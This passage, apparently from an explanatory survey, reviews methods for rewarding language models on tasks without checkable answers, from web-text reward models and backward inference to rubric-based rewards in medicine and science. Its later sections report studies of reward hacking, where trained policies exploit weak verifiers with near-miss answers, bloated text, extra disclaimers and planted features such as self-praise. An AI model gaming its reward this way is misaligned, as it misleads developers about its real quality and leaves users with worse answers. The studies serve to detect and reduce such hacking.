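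The 72-billion-parameter model also marked the final tests, which may favour policies trained on its marks, though these agreed closely with GPT-4o's. The larger limitation is that, although Su and colleagues automated the grading, experts still had to write every reference answer. The method extends automatic marking to more questions that have a right answer, but not to tasks without one, such as writing a poem.

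Web pages provide much more human writing at no extra cost. In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) cut mathematical web text into passages and split each passage into an opening and a continuation. They used the Bradley-Terry loss to train a reward model to score each opening's true continuation above the continuations of other passages. Comparing each true continuation in a batch of 32 passages with the other 31 gives 32 × 31 = 992 comparisons.

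Continuations from unrelated documents proved too easy to reject. When Fan and colleagues split the text only at sentence boundaries, the reward model gained 0.8 points on RewardBench v2, a test of how often reward models pick the better answer. When they also allowed splits in mid-sentence, it gained 7.7. They attribute the difference to the mix of passages, since splitting only at sentence boundaries discarded a lot of text and left batches of mostly unrelated passages. With looser splitting, many wrong continuations came from the same document as the right one, which made them harder to reject.

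A Llama model with three billion parameters improved from 26.8% to 42.0% on a mathematics benchmark when its policy was trained with a reward model that had learned from web text. It reached 41.9% and 43.9% with two reward models trained on 26 million curated comparisons. As a control, Fan and colleagues also trained the policy with the first reward model before it had learned anything from web text, and the policy reached 39.9%. The web text therefore added only 2.1 of the 15.2 points, and it added about one point in each of the other three comparisons.

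This reward may also not transfer to stories or advice, which Fan and colleagues didn't try in policy training. A model can recognise a true continuation largely by spotting which text belongs with the opening. A policy's answers to one prompt usually all belong with it, so the reward has to score the best one highest. The signal may be more useful as preparation for training on human labels. After further training on human preferences, a reward model that had started with web text gained about 10 points on RewardBench v2, compared with 6.5 for one that had not.

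### Guessing the question from the answer

Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026), in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, turn the judge's task around. They show a small language model only the answer and ask it to guess the instruction. The reward is the overlap between the words of the guess and those of the real instruction:

overlap = 2 × shared words / total words in both

In one example, a model has to name the animal that symbolises the United States and answers "pandas", which leads to a guess that the instruction was about China. If the two instructions are "the animal that symbolizes the U.S." and "the animal that symbolizes China", they have 6 and 5 words and share 4, so the overlap is (2 × 4)/(6 + 5) = 8/11, or 0.73. A completely wrong answer loses only about a quarter of the reward because the two instructions differ by so few words. GRPO can still learn from this if the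 right answers in the group score higher.

Like ROUGE, this method counts shared words, but it compares instructions instead of answers, so two very different answers can both score well. For example, a reader could guess the same request from either of Lambert's goldfish poems, but also from a bad goldfish poem. The method should therefore be good at detecting off-topic answers but poor at ranking on-topic ones.

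The results fit this expectation. Wang, Brahman and colleagues tested 13 small models on four parts of RewardBench 2, where the task is to pick the best of four answers and guessing gives 25%. Backward inference averaged 59.6% on staying on topic, 27.9% on factual accuracy, 27.2% on mathematics and 23.3% on following precise instructions. The overall average of 34.5% is well above the 17% to 21% that the same models achieved as ordinary judges, but nearly all of the advantage over guessing comes from the on-topic part.

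Wang, Brahman and colleagues trained a policy on 12,000 prompts from real users, using a four-billion-parameter reward model. The policy's average score on five benchmarks rose from 62.3 to 64.9 with backward inference, and to 64.1 when the same reward model graded answers directly. The prompts were open-ended, but all five benchmarks have checkable answers, so they can't measure whether the policy became better at writing or giving advice.

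The reward penalises a proper refusal, because a good refusal doesn't carry out the instruction. A policy could also raise its score by restating the request. When the researchers inserted a paraphrase of the instruction into bad answers, backward inference still picked the best answer more often than LLM judges did under attacks designed for them. But a fixed paraphrase is a mild test compared with a policy that has thousands of training steps to find a more effective exploit.

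### Do such rewards only sharpen?

If a reward brings no outside information about the task, training may only make the model more confident in what it already favoured, which researchers call sharpening. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) analyses the case in which a model is rewarded for giving its own most common answer. Suppose it answers 12 to a problem 40% of the time and 13, the correct answer, 30% of the time. If each round of training triples the odds of the most common answer, the share of 12 rises to 67%, 86% and then 95%, and the share of 13 falls below 3%. If 13 had been the most common answer at the start, the same training would have raised the model's accuracy and looked like learning.

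*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) compares sharpening with a task reward, using the same training procedure for both. One version rewards correct answers. In the other, the reward is the log probability that the starting model gave to the answer, which is pure sharpening. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Model and test | Before training | Task reward, end of training | Sharpening, best checkpoint | Sharpening, end of training |
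|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 29.5 | 40.9 | 35.4 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 27.6 | 32.2 | 28.5 | 19.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH-500 | 58.3 | 66.9 | 63.5 | 19.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH-500 | 38.2 | 51.5 | 40.9 | 1.9 |

Sharpening helped for a while and then ruined the models, even though the reward kept rising. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so longer answers are nearly always less probable. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.35, and a hundred give 0.00003. The policy therefore learned to write very short answers. When Mittal and colleagues calculated the reward over a fixed length instead, the Llama model finished at 44.5%, compared with 50.6% for the task reward under the same conditions. Without the collapse, sharpening delivered about half of the improvement that the task reward did.

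Developers could also stop at the best checkpoint, but they need an answer key to find it, and a fuzzy task has none.

These experiments cover only mathematics. Mittal and colleagues define tasks with subjective criteria but don't test any, and He and colleagues also use only checkable problems. Neither team tests SARL, web-text rewards or backward inference. The objection applies most directly to rewards computed from a model's own confidence or agreement with itself. Reference answers and web text add information from outside the policy, and backward inference at least compares the answer with the user's request.

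It is harder to tell whether SARL is a form of sharpening, because its reward uses only the policy's own reasoning, yet a reasoning trace can score well without being probable. In the mathematics runs, SARL kept the policy closer to its starting point than the other methods did, and its outputs stayed varied for most of the training, which is unlike sharpening. The WildBench table also provides a small test on fuzzy tasks, because it includes EMPO, which is a sharpening reward. EMPO left the score roughly unchanged with two judges and lowered it by 7 points with the third. This evidence is limited because it comes from a single run of one model. It makes sharpening an unlikely explanation for SARL's gain, but it doesn't show that structure is a good measure of quality.

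Collapse may not be inevitable either. He and colleagues saw it in nearly every setting they tried, but *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) reports that models which start out confident never collapse, even in much longer training. The risk of collapse grows with the size of the training set and with how widely the starting model spreads its probability. If that holds beyond mathematics, open-ended prompts would be especially risky, since they allow many different answers. Even a model that sharpened without collapsing would be worse at tasks such as story writing if it always used the same plot, though giving the same answer every time is fine for a sum.

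## Rubrics as Rewards in medicine and science

SARL would give a safe dose of a drug and a dangerous one the same reward if the reasoning behind them had the same structure. Distinguishing them takes some medical knowledge, which a rubric supplies as a list of written criteria. An LLM judge checks each answer against the list. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write a separate rubric for each of about 40,000 questions in medicine and science, then trained a small model using the resulting scores as rewards. They did the work at Scale AI, which sells training data to AI developers.

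Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, already used written criteria for safety training. Developers write a list of general principles, and a model applies them when it produces or evaluates training data. Wolfe points out in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* that developers can edit the list when their requirements change, whereas if they relied on human comparisons, they would have to collect new ones. But a principle broad enough for every request can't include the right dose for one patient, so Gunjal and colleagues made their criteria specific to each question.

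### Writing a rubric for one question

The model that writes the rubric (GPT-4o for medicine, o3-mini for science) receives the question and a reference answer. Its instructions ask for 7 to 20 criteria, each a single sentence that a non-expert could check without looking anything up. The judge is a cheaper model, GPT-4o-mini, so the rubric has to supply knowledge that the judge may lack. The medical rubrics average 7.5 criteria, close to the minimum. Each criterion belongs to one of four categories:

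| Category | What it covers | Share of medical criteria | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential | Facts and safety checks without which the answer is invalid | 31% | 1.0 |
| Important | Key reasoning, completeness and clarity | 34% | 0.7 |
| Optional | Helpful style or extra depth | 22% | 0.3 |
| Pitfall | Mistakes and omissions that are common on this question | 13% | 0.9 |

The reference answers are meant to bring expert judgement into the rubrics. They came from the public datasets that supplied the questions. According to Scale AI's summary of the work, either a human expert or a stronger language model can write a reference answer.

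Reference answers also differ in how much they contribute to the rubric. One science question asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene, and how "immulcifiers" (apparently a misspelling of emulsifiers) affect solubility. The reference answer is a single sentence stating that ethanol is the better solvent, and only one of the rubric's seven criteria comes from it. The model based the other six on the question and its own knowledge, and copied "immulcifiers" into a criterion it labelled important.

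### Turning the criteria into a reward

In the explicit version, the judge decides yes or no on each criterion separately, and a program computes:

reward = total weight of the satisfied criteria / total weight of all the criteria

The division keeps the reward between 0 and 1 however long the rubric is. A verifiable reward is the special case where the only criterion is that the answer matches the known solution.

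One of the medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 50-year-old man who weighs 65 kg and has severe metabolic acidosis (a build-up of acid in the blood) should receive in the first four hours. The reference answer multiplies his base deficit (a measure of the excess acid) by his weight and by 0.3, which gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents (mEq). It then recommends starting with only about 150 mEq, for safety.

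Suppose a policy gives this short answer: "Give about 150 mEq over the first four hours. Correct only part of the deficit at first, because rapid overcorrection can cause complications." Suppose it also gives a longer answer that goes through the patient's figures, calculates the 780 mEq, explains the danger of correcting everything at once and recommends 390 mEq. Under the rubric for this question, the two invented answers score as follows:

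| Criterion | Category | Weight | Short answer | Longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the right formula | Essential | 1.0 | no | yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | Essential | 1.0 | yes | no |
| Explains why the first correction is partial | Important | 0.7 | yes | yes |
| Shows the calculation step by step | Important | 0.7 | no | yes |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | Important | 0.7 | no | yes |
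| Interprets the base deficit | Optional | 0.3 | no | yes |
| Avoids omitting the risk of overcorrection | Pitfall | 0.9 | yes | yes |
| **Reward** | | **5.3** | **2.6/5.3 = 0.49** | **4.3/5.3 = 0.81** |

The longer answer recommends 2.6 times the reference dose and still earns far more. The instructions for writing rubrics define an essential criterion as one without which the answer is invalid, but an answer that misses the dose loses only 1.0/5.3, or 19%, of the reward. Wolfe describes a remedy from another project, *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, in which an answer that fails a critical criterion loses all credit for the others. This veto would make the reward depend even more on the reference answer, though, because a doctor with good reasons for a different first dose would score nothing.

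Gunjal and colleagues say they word pitfalls positively, so that a good answer satisfies them. But the pitfall in the bicarbonate rubric begins "Does not mention the risks". A judge that applied this literally would mark it as satisfied when an answer left out the warning, and the formula would add 0.9 for the omission.

Fixed weights can also work poorly for training. If all 16 answers to the bicarbonate question recommend 150 mEq, that criterion adds the same amount to every score, and GRPO removes it when it subtracts the mean. In *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, a later Scale AI paper, Tyagi, Guo and colleagues argue that using fixed weights confuses a criterion's importance with how much the policy can currently learn from it. Their method keeps the human weights for evaluation but shifts training towards criteria the policy can still learn from.

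In the implicit version, the judge reads the whole rubric, including the category labels, and gives the answer a single rating from 1 to 10, which a program rescales to between 0 and 1. The judge can treat a wrong dose as disqualifying or overlook it, and we can't tell which happened from the rating alone. The implicit version also needs far fewer judgements. With 16 answers and 7.5 criteria per question, it takes 16 judgements, while the explicit version takes about 120.

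### Results on HealthBench and GPQA-Diamond

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, for 300 steps with GRPO. They compared the two rubric rewards with three simpler ones:

- a direct rating, in which the judge sees only the question and the answer and gives a score from 1 to 10
- a reference rating, in which the judge also sees the reference answer
- a fixed rubric with the same four general criteria for every question, such as being concise and free of factual errors

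Gunjal and colleagues tested the medical policies on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by physicians, and the science policies on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. In the version published at the ICLR conference in 2026, they report that the best rubric method, the implicit one, beat direct ratings by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond. The fixed rubric did worse than the question-specific ones, which suggests that general principles leave out too much. However, the fixed rubric had only four short criteria, so it is a much weaker test of that idea than a full constitution would be.

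These percentages are relative gains. In the first preprint, which Gunjal and colleagues posted in July 2025, the implicit rubric scored 0.3194 on 1,000 of the HealthBench conversations, compared with 0.2489 for a simple rating. That is a relative gain of 28%, or about seven points out of a hundred. The gain also depends heavily on the setting. In a separate comparison with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the implicit rubric scored 27.9% and the direct rating 25.3%, a relative gain of 10%.

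GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench test, so a policy that had learned to suit that judge would have had an advantage there. The science result is less open to this objection because multiple-choice questions have fixed answers, but it can't show whether the policy's explanations improved.

The 31% figure also combines the advantage of using a rubric with that of having information from reference answers. The rubrics contained much of what the reference answers said, whereas the judge giving direct ratings never saw a reference answer. Gunjal and colleagues describe the implicit rubric's gains over the reference rating as small but consistent.

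### How much the expert answer adds

In a second experiment, Gunjal and colleagues separated the effect of the rubric from that of the reference. They trained policies on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts, for which physicians had already written rubrics, and tested the policies on another 1,000.

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Direct rating | 23.9% |
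| Reference rating | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, with reference | 35.9% |

The benefit of expert answers depended heavily on how they were used. Imitating them gave the worst result, showing them to the judge gave 31.7%, and turning them into rubrics first gave 35.9%.

Rubrics written without a reference delivered about two thirds of the improvement over direct ratings (8.1 of 12.0 points), although Gunjal and colleagues call expert guidance crucial. Adding the reference contributed the other 3.9 points. The policy scored 31.9% even when the rubrics came from a Qwen model of its own size, seven billion parameters. Some of the improvement may reflect the test, because HealthBench also counts satisfied criteria, and a policy that learns from any checklist to cover more ground will probably do better on another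 checklist.

"Rubrics as Rewards" also says that its weakest rubric method "significantly surpasses" the reference rating, but the difference is 0.3 points. A difference that small means little here, because what appears to be the same configuration, with a model-written rubric and a reference, scores 35.9% in one part of the paper and 37.2% in another. The 1.1-point lead of model-written rubrics over physician-written ones is therefore not evidence that models write better rubrics. It does suggest that a developer who has good reference answers gains little from paying physicians to write rubrics, at least for a small policy like this one.

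With the full rubrics, the score was 37.2%. Using only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%, so the less important criteria were useful. Removing the category labels raised it to 38.8%, even though they are a prominent part of the method. Removing the pitfalls made no difference. Gunjal and colleagues suspect this is because models are bad at predicting which mistakes a policy will make, but the wording of the pitfalls could be another reason.

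### Why small judges benefit most

A rubric breaks the hard question of how good an answer is into several easier ones. This should help weak judges more than strong ones, and Gunjal and colleagues tested this prediction in two ways.

Rubrics as Rewards first used the model o3 to worsen 3,027 HealthBench answers that clinicians had approved, for example by removing a safety warning or a dosage. Judge models of every size tested picked the original more often when they had a rubric, and the smallest gained the most. The test favours rubrics based on the reference answer, since these may list the facts that o3 removed. Rubrics written without a reference still beat direct ratings, but by less.

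The other test used the judges in training. This test matters more because Liu and colleagues had found that judges with similar accuracy on fixed answers can produce very different policies.

| Judge used in training | Direct rating | Implicit rubric | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 22.0% | 26.7% | +4.7 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 24.9% | 25.0% | +0.1 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 25.4% | 26.2% | +0.8 |
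| GPT-4o-mini | 25.3% | 27.9% | +2.6 |

The smallest judge again gained the most, and with a rubric it produced a better policy than either of the larger Qwen judges. But the gain doesn't shrink steadily with size. The 14-billion-parameter judge gained almost nothing, and GPT-4o-mini gained more than the 32-billion-parameter judge. The smallest judge's gain is large enough to take seriously, but the order of the others could easily change in a second run. The runs also lasted only 300 steps, which is too short to learn much about how well rubrics work when a policy has longer to find their weaknesses.

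### Where criteria can come from

The most direct way to get rubric criteria is to have experts write them. HealthBench contains about 48,000 criteria written by clinicians, but few projects have access to that much expert time. *ClinAlign* (2026) reduces the work by having clinicians select, edit and extend criteria that a model has proposed. This produced 7,034 examples and 119 more general principles. Experts can also correct a rubric repeatedly during training, or a model can infer criteria from prose that experts have already published.

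*Rubrics as Rewards* bases each rubric on a reference answer, so people don't have to write or check the criteria, but a person or a stronger model has to answer every training question well. This approach suits medicine and science, where good answers to a question share many facts, better than it suits poetry. A rubric based on one poem about a goldfish might require a bowl, and so penalise a good poem set in a pond.

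#### Yes/no principles from written comments

People often explain what they like or dislike about an answer without being asked for a rubric. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) extract criteria from such comments. They used a public dataset in which more than 7,000 annotators commented on pairs of answers to about 40,800 prompts, with up to three written comments per answer. A language model turned the comments into principles with yes/no verdicts. For example, a remark that some code would be better with inline comments becomes "includes inline comments: no".

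The model had to cite the part of the comment that supported each principle, and a program discarded the principle if the citation didn't resemble anything in the comment. Wang, Zeng and colleagues also dropped principles that an answer only partly fulfilled, because annotators may understand "partly" differently. Finally, they kept a principle only if the comments of every other annotator contained a similar one. This step removed most of the discarded principles, reducing the total from 1.2 million to about 100,000. Three volunteers then checked a sample of 126, and their majority verdict agreed with the extraction 88.9% of the time.

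The resulting reward model takes a prompt, an answer and a principle, and predicts whether the answer satisfies the principle. A developer can choose whether to reward clarity, accuracy or something else each time they use the model, which a Bradley-Terry reward model doesn't allow. Wang, Zeng and colleagues report that their models outperformed Bradley-Terry models trained on matching data.

This method still needs several people to write a paragraph about each answer, and its consensus filter determines whose judgement counts. The most common words in the surviving principles are clarity, accuracy and relevance, which nearly everyone notices. If one of three editors praises a story for an unreliable narrator and the others don't mention it, the filter removes that principle. This probably removes mistakes when the questions are factual, but it may also remove the most perceptive comments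 about fiction.

#### Training the rubric writer and the judge together

Comparisons are easier to collect than comments, but they don't come with reasons. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a model to supply them. Their system, Rubric-ARM, has two parts, both based on an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model. A generator reads a prompt and writes a rubric, and a judge uses the rubric to choose between two answers. The reward is 1 if the judge's choice matches the preference label and 0 otherwise.

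Training both parts at once is unstable because each part's target changes as the other learns. Xu and colleagues therefore alternate between training the judge with the generator fixed and training the generator with the judge fixed. They train the judge first because, by their analysis, the generator's updates are noisier early in training. The finished system improved average accuracy on reward-model benchmarks by 4.7%. To train a policy, it compares each answer with a baseline answer from the same policy, in both orders. The reward is 1 if the new answer wins both comparisons, 0.5 if it wins one and 0 if it wins neither.

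Rubric-ARM uses no human-written criteria, but it still needs preference labels. These come from the dataset *OpenRubrics* (2026). *OpenRubrics* asks a model which criteria separate a preferred answer from a rejected one, then discards rubrics that don't reproduce the preference. Wolfe notes that a panel of reward models, rather than people, chose the preferred answers for some science and medical questions in the full dataset.

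A rubric can also lead to the correct choice without giving the real reason for it. If labellers prefer long summaries, as OpenAI's did in 2020, a criterion that asks for more detail will predict their choices well and earn the generator a high reward. But people can read the criterion and object to it, which they can't do with an ordinary reward model.

#### Criteria without human labels

*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) removed preference labels as well. Its pipeline collects five answers from a stronger model and three from a weaker one, drafts five rubrics, and checks how often each model's answers satisfy each criterion. It keeps the rubric with the largest average gap between the two models. For example, if four of the five stronger answers and one of the three weaker ones satisfy a criterion, its gap is 0.80 − 0.33 = 0.47.

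The pipeline then looks for missing criteria. In one step, a model writes an answer meant to satisfy every criterion so far. A reviewer that hasn't seen the rubric lists what the answer lacks, and these points become new criteria. In another step, a model writes deliberately poor answers to find faults that the rubric doesn't penalise. A final step deletes criteria with a gap below −0.10, along with any that an evasive answer could satisfy.

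Answer rankings based on these rubrics agreed with rankings based on expert-written rubrics 9% better than those from the best competing automatic method. A nine-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with these rubrics scored 4.5% higher on HealthBench than the same model trained with rubrics from the strongest automatic alternative.

The stronger model replaces the human judge here. This is reasonable when one model is much better than the other, as in Tkachenko and colleagues' example of GPT-6 and GPT-4. But a mistake that both models make produces no gap, and a habit that only the stronger model has, such as a particular layout, can be mistaken for quality. Tkachenko and colleagues also needed expert-written rubrics from four benchmarks to evaluate the generated ones.

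## How models exploit rubrics

In the Rubrics as Rewards experiments, GPT-4o-mini both gave the training reward and graded the HealthBench test. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), by another team at Scale AI, used different judges for training and testing. This let the team separate two failures. A judge may credit criteria that an answer doesn't meet, or the rubric may leave something out, so that an answer meets every criterion and is still bad.

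### One judge for training, three for checking

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO in four runs, two on medical questions and two on science questions. The two runs in each field differed only in the verifier, their term for the judge that gives the training reward. One used GPT-4o-mini and the other used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-4o-mini costs much less to run, which is partly why developers still use models like it.

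A panel of three frontier models from different companies, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then graded the policies' answers with the same rubrics and instructions. Their grades had no effect on training. On the untrained model's answers, the weak verifier disagreed with the panel's majority on 17% of medical criteria and 24% of science criteria, compared with about 8% for the strong verifier. The weak verifier mostly erred by accepting criteria it should have rejected. In science, it wrongly accepted 19.8% of all criteria and wrongly rejected 4.4%.

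### The exploitation rate

A rising training reward mixes real improvement with exploited mistakes. To separate them, Mahmoud and colleagues look only at criteria that the verifier credits now but did not credit 25 steps earlier:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

Here is an invented example, using some of the criteria for the bicarbonate question:

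| Criterion | Weight | Verifier at step 100 | Verifier at step 125 | Panel judges rejecting it at step 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | yes | yes | 0 |
| Uses the right formula | 1.0 | no | yes | 0 |
| Explains why the first correction is partial | 0.7 | no | yes | 3 |
| Interprets the base deficit | 0.3 | no | yes | 2 |
| Shows the calculation | 0.7 | no | no | 3 |

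The newly credited criteria weigh 1.0 + 0.7 + 0.3 = 2.0. The explanation is the only one that all three judges reject, so the rate is 0.7/2.0 = 35%. The base deficit doesn't count because one judge accepts it, which makes the measure conservative. The real calculation pools the criteria for 300 test questions.

With the weak verifier, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. When trained on medicine with the weak verifier, policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% and rose about 25 points, so the problem isn't limited to small policies.

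The untrained model met only about a quarter of the medical criteria, so a verifier that wrongly accepts 10% of criteria gives roughly a third of its credits by mistake, which helps explain the starting rate of 39%. The later rise may also have a cause besides exploitation. Answers vary between samples, so a verifier can credit a criterion, drop it and credit it again, and these borderline cases probably make up a larger share of the new credits once the policy has little left to learn. The panel's scores avoid this problem. In medicine with the weak verifier, they rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the verifier's score kept rising.

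HealthBench, with its physician-written criteria, provided a check from outside the experiment. GPT-4.1 graded the medical policies' answers to 1,000 of its conversations (scores in percent):

| Step | Weak verifier | Strong verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| 200 | 29.3 | 30.3 |
| 350 | 28.5 | 31.9 |
| 450 | 27.7 | 31.6 |

The weak-verifier policy peaked at step 200. Mahmoud and colleagues report that it had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, although the scores they list imply about a fifth (1.5 of 7.8 points). It still finished well above the untrained model, so by this measure the training after step 200 was mostly wasted. Each configuration had only one run, so the 1.5-point drop could partly be chance. The 3.9-point gap between the two policies at the end is harder to attribute to chance.

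### What the verifiers got wrong

The four runs produced 53,447 incorrect credits. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the verifier's explanation and the panel's objections and wrote a sentence on what the verifier had failed to enforce. A smaller model sorted these sentences into three groups of similar size. The table illustrates the groups with invented answers and a criterion from one of the rubrics. The criterion requires an answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy and that this dilutes the blood.

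| Verifier error | Share | An answer that could wrongly earn credit |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Plasma volume increases more than red cell mass. |
| Treats something implied as if the answer had stated it | 34.6% | Mild anaemia is common in pregnancy and usually harmless. |
| Matches the topic or a related idea instead of the exact claim | 29.4% | Blood volume changes during pregnancy. |

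The most common error was accepting a criterion that the answer only partly met, even though the grading instructions told every judge to reject it in that case. The weak verifier made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. The policies apparently learned to produce more near misses of the kinds that verifiers already accepted, rather than discovering a special trick. Splitting compound criteria into single requirements should prevent some of these errors, but not those caused by loose matching.

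### When the rubric leaves something out

To test whether the rubric was incomplete, Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the medical policy of the strong-verifier run with the untrained model's answers on 500 questions. The panel judged each pair with the rubric and again without it. The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't.

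The judges working without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

A possible reason is that the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style feature. These criteria carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. Rubric writers can easily list the facts an answer should mention, but they can't list every way it might mislead or ramble. During training, the share of "contain this" criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid this" criteria they met fell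 from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest rise was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Answers also grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

Mahmoud and colleagues are careful to call this evidence correlational. They didn't train a policy on rebalanced rubrics, which would be the obvious test.

A stronger verifier also reduced the drop in overall quality, as rated by judges without the rubric, but did not prevent it. In medicine, quality fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak verifier and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. The best of the four policies, trained on science with the strong verifier, won only 37.6% of comparisons with the model it started from.

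### How far to trust the reference judges

The judges without the rubric still had detailed instructions, which included counting false claims and scoring a long list with several errors below a short accurate answer. The scale for factual correctness was also based on the number of errors, with a 5 for one or two and a 3 for three or four. An answer nearly three times as long will therefore lose marks even if the same share of its claims is wrong. This may explain most of the lost marks. As answers met more of the "contain this" criteria, they made more incorrect claims (a correlation of 0.20), but the share of incorrect claims hardly changed (−0.01). The policy probably became wordy more than careless, though a patient reading its answers would still see more false statements.

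The same comparison on HealthBench questions gave a milder result. Overall quality fell from 4.64 to 4.41, and a majority of the panel preferred the untrained model on about 57% of the questions with a clear winner. Mahmoud and colleagues link the weaker effects to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, where "avoid this" criteria carry 22.5% of the weight. That balance can't explain the smaller drop in quality, because the policy never trained on those rubrics and the judges rating quality never saw them. A more likely explanation is that answers to these questions grew less, to about 3,400 characters.

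When tested against experts' marks, the strong verifier judged individual criteria about as well as the panel's members. Medical and science experts had marked about 3,200 criteria in each field as met or unmet. The panel's members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, which averages accuracy on the met and unmet criteria and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The strong verifier scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, and the weak verifier scored 76.3 and 74.5. Some of the panel's rejections of 15% to 28% of new credits in the strong-verifier runs may therefore reflect disagreement between equally good judges. The experts marked answers by GPT-4 models, which had not trained against any of these verifiers, so the scores may not hold for models that had.

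Errors that all the judges share would instead hide some exploitation. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable verifiers, cites the earlier experiment with reasoning judges, where the model ended up exploiting the gold judge. The contrast between the weak and strong verifiers is well supported, since the same panel graded both. The exact exploitation rates are much less certain, and only readers with medical training could settle whether the longer answers are worse.

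### A stopping signal without a judge

Grading every checkpoint with three frontier models is expensive. As a substitute, Mahmoud and colleagues propose the self-internalization gap, which uses only the policy's own probabilities. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt and have it write ten answers to each question. They then calculate how probable those answers are, per token, with the rubric in the prompt and without it:

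gap = average log probability without the rubric − average log probability with the rubric

For example, if the averages are −0.8 without the rubric and −0.5 with it, the gap is −0.3. If training raises the first figure to −0.6 and leaves the other unchanged, the gap shrinks to −0.1. A gap near zero means the policy already tends to write what it would write if it could see the rubric.

This works only if answers written with access to the rubric score well on it, and they did. The panel gave the untrained medical model 0.75 when the model could read the rubric, about twice what any weak-verifier checkpoint scored without the rubric.

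Within each run, the gap's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak verifiers, the gap stopped closing in mid-training, within 100 steps of the panel's peak, although nothing in the training reward suggested stopping. Across the three sizes of medical policy, stopping when the gap was smallest lost at most 0.13% of the panel's score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the highest training reward. The gap was an accurate signal, but ignoring it in these runs would have lowered the panel's score only slightly.

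The gap also can't detect an incomplete rubric, because it measures progress towards answers written to satisfy that rubric. With the strong verifier, the gap kept closing until the end of training, yet judges not given the rubric preferred the untrained model.

### Planting a bias to watch it spread

The errors above come from misapplying a criterion, but LLM judges also favour features unrelated to the criteria, such as self-praise in an answer. These biases are hard to study in ordinary training, where several act together and nobody knows an answer's true quality. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, June 2026) avoids this problem by deliberately adding known biases to the reward. The reward is an ordinary judge's score, plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge finds a chosen feature in the answer.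 The features were certain words, a phrase of blessing, self-praise and a particular layout.

They trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two tasks, following instructions and answering HealthBench questions. In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to get the bonus while the ordinary score stalled or fell. In the other two, the feature may have been too rare in the policy's answers for training to reinforce it.

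The hacking started at very different times. Wang, Hao and colleagues relate the timing to an odds ratio, which compares how common the feature was in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps. A ratio of 1 means the feature was equally common in both, and a lower ratio means it was rarer in good answers.

| Task | Planted preference | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
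| Following instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Following instructions | Layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| HealthBench | Blessing | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

GRPO makes everything about a high-scoring answer more likely, including features that didn't earn the score. A feature that often appears in good answers therefore becomes common sooner. Six runs of one small model are weak evidence for this, but the order within each task is consistent with it.

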